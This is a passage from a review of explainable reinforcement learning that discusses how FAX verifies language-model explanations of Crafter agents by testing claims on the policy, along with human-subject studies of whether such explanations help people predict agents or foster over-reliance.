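SHAP doesn't meet this standard because the contributions it calculates are approximate and depend on a set of background examples. It can suggest that a nearby tree mattered, but it is better evidence if the agent changes its action after the tree disappears.

FAX produces an explanation in five stages:

1. The language model decides what information it needs and runs the tools.
2. It drafts an answer to the user's question.
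3. It divides the draft into separate claims and notes the evidence for each one.
4. It tests doubtful claims on the policy, using up to three tool calls per claim.
5. It writes the final answer from the draft and the test results.

Claims are doubtful if they rest on SHAP, HIGHLIGHTS or the language model's general knowledge, or if they conflict with the state. Each test of a doubtful claim is supposed to be one the claim could fail. The language model keeps claims that pass and removes or rewrites those that fail. If a test is invalid or its result is unclear, the language model leaves the claim out or presents it as uncertain.

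### Following one claim through the tests

Kim and colleagues give the example of a draft explanation in which an agent makes a stone pickaxe because it is prioritizing gathering iron. In Crafter, a player needs a stone pickaxe to mine iron, so anyone who knows the game might write this without any evidence about the agent. Kim and colleagues suggest removing the iron and checking what the agent does, but they don't report a result, so the results in the following version are invented.

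The policy receives 104 features. They include 63 map tiles, the player's inventory and health, and a list of the achievements unlocked so far. This list suggests a rival explanation, since an agent that earns reward for new achievements might make its first stone pickaxe just to unlock one. Three possible edits would test the two explanations as follows:

| Edit | Expected if the agent wants the iron | Expected if it wants the achievement |
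|---|---|---|
| Replace the visible iron with ordinary stone | It does something else | It makes the pickaxe |
| Mark the stone pickaxe achievement as unlocked | It makes the pickaxe | It does something else |
| Take away the stone in its inventory | It does something else | It does something else |

The third edit can't distinguish between the two explanations because both predict the same result. An explainer could still mistakenly present the change in action as support for the claim about iron.

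Suppose the agent still makes the pickaxe after the iron disappears, but does something else once the achievement is marked as unlocked. Under FAX, the first result would refute the claim about the visible iron. The second seems to confirm the rival explanation, but the edit has created an impossible situation. Tools in Crafter don't wear out, so a player who has unlocked the achievement still has the pickaxe. An unlocked achievement without a pickaxe never occurred in training, so the policy's response to it may be weak evidence for the rival explanation.

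Adding a pickaxe to the inventory would make the situation realistic, but an agent that wanted iron wouldn't need a second pickaxe either, so FAX should treat the rival explanation as inconclusive. A suitable final answer would be: "The agent made a stone pickaxe even when there was no iron in view. It may have been trying to unlock the achievement." This is less satisfying than the draft, but it gives the user a tested fact and labels the motive as a guess.

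### Scoring the behaviour that an explanation predicts

To test FAX, Kim and colleagues built CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, a set of 41 questions about three trained agents. Diamond Seeker earns extra reward for diamond-related achievements, Item Hoarder earns it for a larger inventory, and Pacifist loses reward for attacking monsters. All three play the same game, so an explanation based only on general knowledge of Crafter can't fit all of them. Two of the agents can make the same move in the same state for different reasons, as with the engineer in Zhang and colleagues' ambiguous room.

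The questions are of four kinds: why an agent did something (such as making a pickaxe instead of a sword), what would happen if the state were different, when the agent would take a certain action, and what it plans to do next.

The score is a form of simulation test. Another run of Qwen3-32B, the evaluator, reads the state, the question and the explanation. It then writes five predictions, each consisting of a claim from the explanation, a change to the state and the action that the agent should take as a result. A program makes each change and runs the policy:

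score = correct predictions / 5

The evaluator's prediction is correct only if it matches the policy's action, so a persuasive explanation gets no credit unless the agent behaves as the explanation implies.

A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the agent's exact action. Suppose the explanation is that Pacifist walks away from zombies. The evaluator places a zombie on the agent's left and predicts that the agent will move right. If the agent moves up, the prediction is wrong, even though the agent did walk away. With 17 possible actions, random predictions would be right about 6% of the time. Kim and colleagues rightly warn that the score is useful for comparing methods but does not measure the share of true statements in an explanation.

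The evaluator also rated each explanation for informativeness and fluency, on scales from 0 to 1:

| Method | Predictions correct | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the tools, without a language model | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Language model that uses the tools freely | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| FAX without the checking stage | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
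| FAX with general reflection instead of checking | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Access to the tools made almost no difference unless the language model also checked its draft. The four methods that used a language model without checking scored between 0.14 and 0.18, and differences that small are within the variation between runs. On "why" questions, the model that used the tools freely scored 0.08, while FAX scored 0.54.

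The language model without tools is the clearest case of an explainer describing what it expects. It received the state, the agent's action and the agent's estimated values for its best few actions, but could not investigate further. Its explanations were as fluent as any and nearly as informative as those from FAX, yet 86% of the predictions based on them were wrong. The evaluator was instructed to rate informativeness by how confident a reader would feel about predicting the agent, regardless of whether the explanation was correct. By that measure, readers would feel almost as confident with these explanations as with those from FAX.

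Kim and colleagues tested whether FAX did better simply because the language model had a second chance to write its answer. They reused 123 drafts, three for each question, and compared each draft with the answer FAX had produced from it and an answer the language model wrote after reflecting on it without tools. FAX scored 0.40, while the drafts and the reflected answers both scored 0.18. FAX did better than reflection on 34 of the 41 questions and worse on four.

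Reflection didn't help, probably because the language model had nothing new to compare the draft with. If it expects an agent to want iron, it will still find the claim about iron reasonable on a second reading. (The answers from FAX that scored 0.40 here are the same ones that scored 0.46 in the main comparison. The evaluator writes new predictions each time, so differences of a few points mean little.)

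### Does FAX understand the agent or report its tests?

The experiment with the drafts shows that the gain came from the checking stage, but not how the checks helped. They may have corrected the language model's idea of the agent, which would improve its predictions in new situations, or they may have supplied a few facts that the evaluator could turn into easy predictions.

If the final answer reports that the agent still makes a pickaxe when there is no iron in view, the evaluator can remove the iron and correctly predict that the agent will make a pickaxe. But this only repeats a test that FAX has already run. In a separate experiment with tables of data, Kim and colleagues reduced the credit for copied predictions to 0.3. They describe no similar reduction for Crafter, so some of the 0.46 may come from repeated tests.

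Giving the ordinary explainer the results of several randomly chosen edits could test this. If it then scored nearly as well as FAX, most of the benefit would come from having any reliable facts about the policy. If FAX still scored much higher, the benefit would come from choosing tests to challenge particular claims.

The evaluator also bases its predictions on what each explanation claims, so different explanations are tested on different predictions. An explanation with a few simple claims may get an easier test than one meant to cover the agent's whole strategy. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reading the score alongside a rating of informativeness, but that rating depends on how useful an explanation seems. Using a fixed set of edited states for each question would be fairer, although some explanations would then be tested on behaviour they don't discuss.

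FAX scored highest regardless of the evaluator, but the size of its gain varied. With the smaller model Qwen3-8B as evaluator, FAX scored 0.28, compared with 0.17 for the unprocessed tool output and 0.16 for FAX without checking.

### Removing the expected answer

Earlier systems of this kind mostly explained classifiers, which sort cases into categories and are simpler than agents. Kim and colleagues therefore also tested FAX on classifiers that predict diabetes, repeat offending (the COMPAS dataset) and credit risk in Germany. A prediction counted as correct if changing a case moved the classifier's estimate in the predicted direction, so random explanations should score about 0.5.

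In this test, the language model without tools scored 0.74 on average, higher than every other method, including FAX at 0.70. It could do this because the classifiers had learned relationships that most people would expect, such as the link between high blood glucose and diabetes.

Kim and colleagues then removed the most important input from each dataset and trained new classifiers. The language model's general knowledge still pointed to the missing input, but the new classifiers couldn't use it.

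| Dataset | Input removed | Without tools: before | After | FAX: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Blood glucose | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| COMPAS | Number of earlier crimes | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| German credit | Size of the loan | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

On COMPAS, the language model without tools fell from the best score of any method to below chance, while FAX's score stayed almost the same. This is good evidence that a high score on a simulation test can come from general knowledge instead of evidence about the system, at least when the system behaves as people expect.

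In the paper's table, the average for the language model without tools is 0.60 after removal, but the mean of the three rows above it is 0.63, so the size of the average fall is slightly uncertain. Both figures are well below the original 0.74.

The result also varied between datasets, since the score for diabetes rose. Each dataset had only 12 questions, and the explainer and evaluator were both Qwen3-8B, a small model that newer ones outperform. Unlike most of the other methods, the language model without tools was not given a description of the dataset in its prompt. The description was missing both before and after removal, so comparing those two scores is more informative than comparing the methods.

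The same idea would work well with agents. An experimenter could train an agent in Unlock with the colours removed from its view, then ask a language model why the agent chose the yellow key. An explainer that relies on expectations will probably mention the yellow door. The agent can't have used that reason, so the mistake would be obvious without judging how convincing the explanation sounds.

### What a test on the policy can miss

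A claim can fail a test even though it gives a real reason for the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent goes to sleep when it is dark or when its energy is low, and at the moment both are true. If FAX tests the claim "it is sleeping because it is dark" by making the scene bright, the agent will still go to sleep because of its low energy. FAX would count the claim as refuted. To find both reasons, it would have to change the light and the energy separately and then together:

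| Light | Energy | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | Low | Sleep |
| Bright | Low | Sleep |
| Dark | High | Sleep |
| Bright | High | Something else |

Testing every combination of two features takes four tests, and ten features would take 1,024. FAX allows only three tool calls per claim, so the language model has to guess which combinations matter. Its general knowledge is useful here, because a bad guess leads to an uninformative test instead of a false explanation.

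A claim can also pass verification for the wrong reason. Removing a tree takes away a source of wood but may also clear a path, and the agent may change direction because of the path. Kim and colleagues instruct the language model to isolate the feature being tested and look for other explanations. They also warn users not to treat "verified" as a guarantee.

Each test in FAX covers a single state and a single action, which is a serious limit for the ten questions about an agent's plans. An agent collecting wood may take the same next action whether or not it plans to build a table later. Testing for the plan would mean running the agent for many steps from the original and edited states, then comparing whether and when it builds the table.

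Claims about a whole strategy also need to be tested from many starting points. For example, GPT-4 Turbo described the short-sighted agent in Unlock as following the wall on its right. An experimenter could take 200 recorded positions with a wall on that side, remove the wall from the agent's view in each one, and count how often the action changed. The count would show how much the wall affects the agent's actions, and recorded positions without a wall could serve as a comparison.

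The method also needs a policy that someone can run on edited states, and features that are easy to edit. The Crafter agents receive labelled features and respond only to the current state. Editing a camera image convincingly is harder, and an agent with a memory might still act on iron it saw earlier.

FAX used an average of 38,663 tokens per question, compared with 14,855 without the checking stage and about 500 for the language model without tools. Many of these tokens come from resending the growing conversation to the model at every stage, so a more efficient design could probably use fewer. The extra tokens are easier to justify for an engineer investigating a crash than for a player curious about one move.

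The main results come from one game, three agents and one older language model, and Kim and colleagues didn't test the explanations on people. A stronger language model might draft better explanations and choose better tests. But even with perfect knowledge of Crafter, it would need evidence from a particular agent to determine whether that agent had learned to seek diamonds, hoard items or avoid fights.

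## Do the explanations help people predict the agent?

A language model used FAX's explanations to predict the agent, so the scores don't measure what a person would learn from the explanations. Studies with human readers measure whether people like an explanation, whether they can predict the agent after reading it, and whether they notice its errors. None of these guarantees the others. A reader might find it very clear that the short-sighted agent in Unlock follows the wall on its right, but still predict the wrong turn at the next corner. Another reader might predict the turn correctly but miss that the same explanation gets the colour of the key wrong.

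### Predicting the next move

Zhang and colleagues tested their decision-path explanations on 29 people, mainly university students. Each participant watched an animation of the search-and-rescue mission, without knowing which strategy the agents followed, and predicted an agent's next move. The participant then read an explanation of the agent's latest move, marked any factual errors in it, and predicted again. The explanation came from one of four sources:

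- a language model that had the decision path
- a language model that had a sample of the agent's states and actions
- a template that put the decision path into words
- a human expert

The results are odds ratios. The odds of a correct prediction are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and an odds ratio is the odds in one condition divided by the odds in another. If people are right half the time without an explanation, their odds are 1. If the odds ratio for adding an explanation is 4, their odds with it are 4, which means they are right 80% of the time.

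People predicted significantly better with the decision-path explanations than with no explanation, the state-based explanations or the template. However, the paper's main text and its appendix assign the odds ratios to different comparisons:

| Decision-path explanations compared with | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.0 | 14.2 |
| Explanations from states and actions | 14.2 | 18.1 |
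| Template | 18.1 | 4.0 |

The appendix is probably right. Participants made a prediction without an explanation before every prediction with one, so the comparison with no explanation had the most data and should have the smallest standard error. The odds ratio of 14.2 has the smallest standard error. The main text would also imply that people did much worse with a list of true conditions than with no explanation.

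If the appendix is right, the template already helped people a good deal, and the language model's rewriting helped them further. The size of that second improvement is uncertain, since the estimated odds ratio is 4 but the standard error implies a range of about 1.5 to 11.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that their explanations worked as well as the expert's, because the difference in accuracy was not significant. This is weak evidence that the two were equally good, because the test used only the 16 pairs of predictions in which one explanation led to the right answer and the other to the wrong one. The reported p-value of 0.455 corresponds to a split of 10 to 6, and only a split of 13 to 3 or wider would have been significant.

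The instructions told participants to predict the move "according to the explanation". An explanation that says the engineer is heading east for the rubble in room (2, 2) almost states the next move. A correct prediction then shows that the explanation named the right destination and that the reader followed it. That is useful, but readers may not have learned the agent's strategy. To test whether they had, the researchers would have to let people read several explanations and then predict moves in a new mission without any.

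### Preferring an explanation that doesn't fit

In another task, participants chose the more helpful of two explanations. This time the animation also showed what the agent did next, so they could check the explanations against its behaviour. They strongly preferred the decision-path explanations to the template, presumably because a paragraph is easier to read than a long list of conditions.

Otherwise, their preferences didn't match how well the explanations helped them predict the agent. They had no significant preference for the decision-path explanations over the state-based ones, which had been far less useful for prediction. They preferred the expert's explanations to the decision-path ones, although both had led to similarly accurate predictions.

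In interviews, some participants admitted that a state-based explanation didn't match the agent's strategy but still rated it as equal or better, reasoning that it could be true of an agent with a different policy. Almost any sensible reason for a move would meet that standard, so an explainer can score well on preference by describing some other agent.

Participants showed no sign of being able to spot hallucinations. Whether they marked an error in an explanation was not significantly related to whether it contained one (odds ratio 1.6, p = 0.61). Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably detect hallucinations and that developers should prevent them at the source. The advice is sensible, but the study was too small to rule out that people can sometimes spot the errors, because the standard error is consistent with an odds ratio anywhere from about 0.3 to 10.

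Real hallucinations didn't significantly reduce the accuracy of people's predictions either, possibly because a false detail often doesn't change the move they predict. If an explanation wrongly says that a distant room is unexplored but correctly says that the engineer is going east, the reader will still predict the right move.

### Text summaries against video clips

Admoni and colleagues ran a larger study of whole-strategy summaries. They recruited 200 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and kept 192 after removing those who failed an attention check or finished implausibly fast. Participants learned the rules of Unlock and watched a two-minute video of either the goal-directed or the short-sighted agent. They then rated two summaries of that agent, SySLLM's text and a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video, on eight qualities, such as clarity and accuracy. Half of the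 participants saw the text summary first.

The text scored higher than the video on all eight qualities, and 75.5% of participants preferred it overall. Admoni and colleagues also report an average rating of 5.97 out of 7 for the strength of this preference, with 4 as neutral. The rating more likely measures how strongly people preferred whichever format they chose than how strongly they preferred the text. If the quarter who chose the video had all answered 3 or lower, almost everyone else would have had to answer 7 to produce that average, and the answers would have varied more than the paper reports.

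The preference is clear, but HIGHLIGHTS-DIV was a weak baseline because its importance score barely varies between moments in Unlock. A video of whole runs, or of moments chosen to illustrate each claim in the text, might have done better.

One participant wrote that the agent in the video seemed to turn at random corners, and added, "The summary explains why." GPT-4 Turbo had only the recorded moves and no direct evidence of why the agent turned, so the participant was accepting a guess as an explanation.

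The second task measured whether people could use the summaries. Each participant received a text or video summary of one agent and matched it to one of three 20-second videos of different agents. They did this once each for the goal-directed, random and short-sighted agents, and earned a bonus if they got all three right. With both formats, participants did better than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the formats for any agent, and neither format was consistently more accurate.

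People who read the text were more confident about the short-sighted agent, by roughly half a standard deviation. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0008), even allowing for the three comparisons. There was no such difference for the other two agents.

### What the two designs leave out

| | Zhang and colleagues | Admoni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 29, mainly students | 192, recruited online |
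| Agents | Hand-written strategies | Two trained agents and a random one |
| Explanation covers | One move | The whole strategy |
| Objective task | Predict the next move | Match a summary to a video |
| Comparison | No explanation, two other kinds of generated text, an expert | Video clips, random guessing |
| Result on the objective task | Better than everything except the expert | No significant difference from video |
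| Preference | Below the expert, level with state-based text | Above video |

Zhang and colleagues' study is the better evidence about prediction, because the students who took part had to predict what the agent would do. But the agents followed hand-written strategies, and the students received a new explanation for every move.

To match a summary to a video, a reader only needs the summary to distinguish one agent from the others. Even a poor description would identify the random agent. A reader could also match the goal-directed agent's summary to the right video and then be surprised by failures the summary left out.

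Neither study shows whether an explanation helps people anticipate failures, which is probably what an engineer most needs. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a trial designed to address that question. The researchers randomly assigned 37 people to receive explanations and 33 to receive none, and asked both groups what had caused an agent to fail. They measured satisfaction, trust and mental effort separately. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests other tasks, such as predicting the agent's next several actions or the action it considers worst. People would find it harder to pass these by copying a destination from the explanation.

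### Confidence without accuracy

People use their confidence to decide when to stop checking. An engineer who feels unsure about the short-sighted agent will run it in a few more rooms before relying on it. If a summary makes the engineer more confident without making their predictions more accurate, they may test less and still be wrong just as often. Admoni and colleagues' result is only weak evidence that summaries raise confidence without accuracy, because the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

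A study of older kinds of explanation gives clearer evidence. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman with different rewards. One was rewarded for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. The researchers showed 100 people game situations, each with an explanation of one agent's decision, and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. The researchers collected 400 answers for each kind of explanation. Random guesses would be right 25% of the time.

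| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 271 | 57% | 3.56 |
| Description and chart of expected rewards | 34.9% | 180 | 37% | 3.01 |
| Sentence about the next action | 28.7% | 220 | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 188 | 24% | 3.23 |

Participants felt they understood the sentence about the next action almost as well as the video, but their predictions after reading it were close to chance. They were confident in more than half of these predictions, but the confident ones were no more accurate than the rest. Judging by the ratings alone, the two explanations would have seemed about equally good.

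People's expectations may have caused some of their mistakes. After reading the sentences, they chose "survive" 144 times and "eat dots" 111 times, although each goal was correct 100 times. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe the agent was playing sensibly. If so, people share a bias with the language models that assumed the engineer was following Rescue, and are unlikely to correct it.

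No language model wrote these explanations, and each participant answered only four questions about each kind of explanation. Some participants said the survey or the explanations confused them. The gap between ratings and accuracy is still large enough that ratings are a poor substitute for a prediction test.

### Accepting wrong answers

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. In the recent over-reliance experiments discussed here, people judge language models' answers to questions, so the results are indirect evidence about explanations of a separate agent. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates eight difficult science and maths problems with answers from DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong. Each of five groups of 25 people saw different material alongside the answers.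 Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
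| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Participants most often found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI, R1, had reached its answer. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote that argument afterwards, so it was not a record of how R1 did so. The group that read it also accepted the most wrong answers.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The table supports this only in part. People who saw the full reasoning accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the rise from 54.2% to 58.0% is about four answers and could easily be chance. The fall to 46.9% with arguments on both sides is also small, though it is in the right direction.

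*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Providing sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones. People also relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies, which suggests that they can notice some problems that are visible in the text.

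The closest equivalent to a source for a claim about an agent is a link to the recorded moves behind it. A summary of the short-sighted agent could show ten moments when it followed the wall on its right, along with any when it turned away. If the "right-wall method" was wrong, readers would then have a reason to doubt it without having to find the exceptions themselves.
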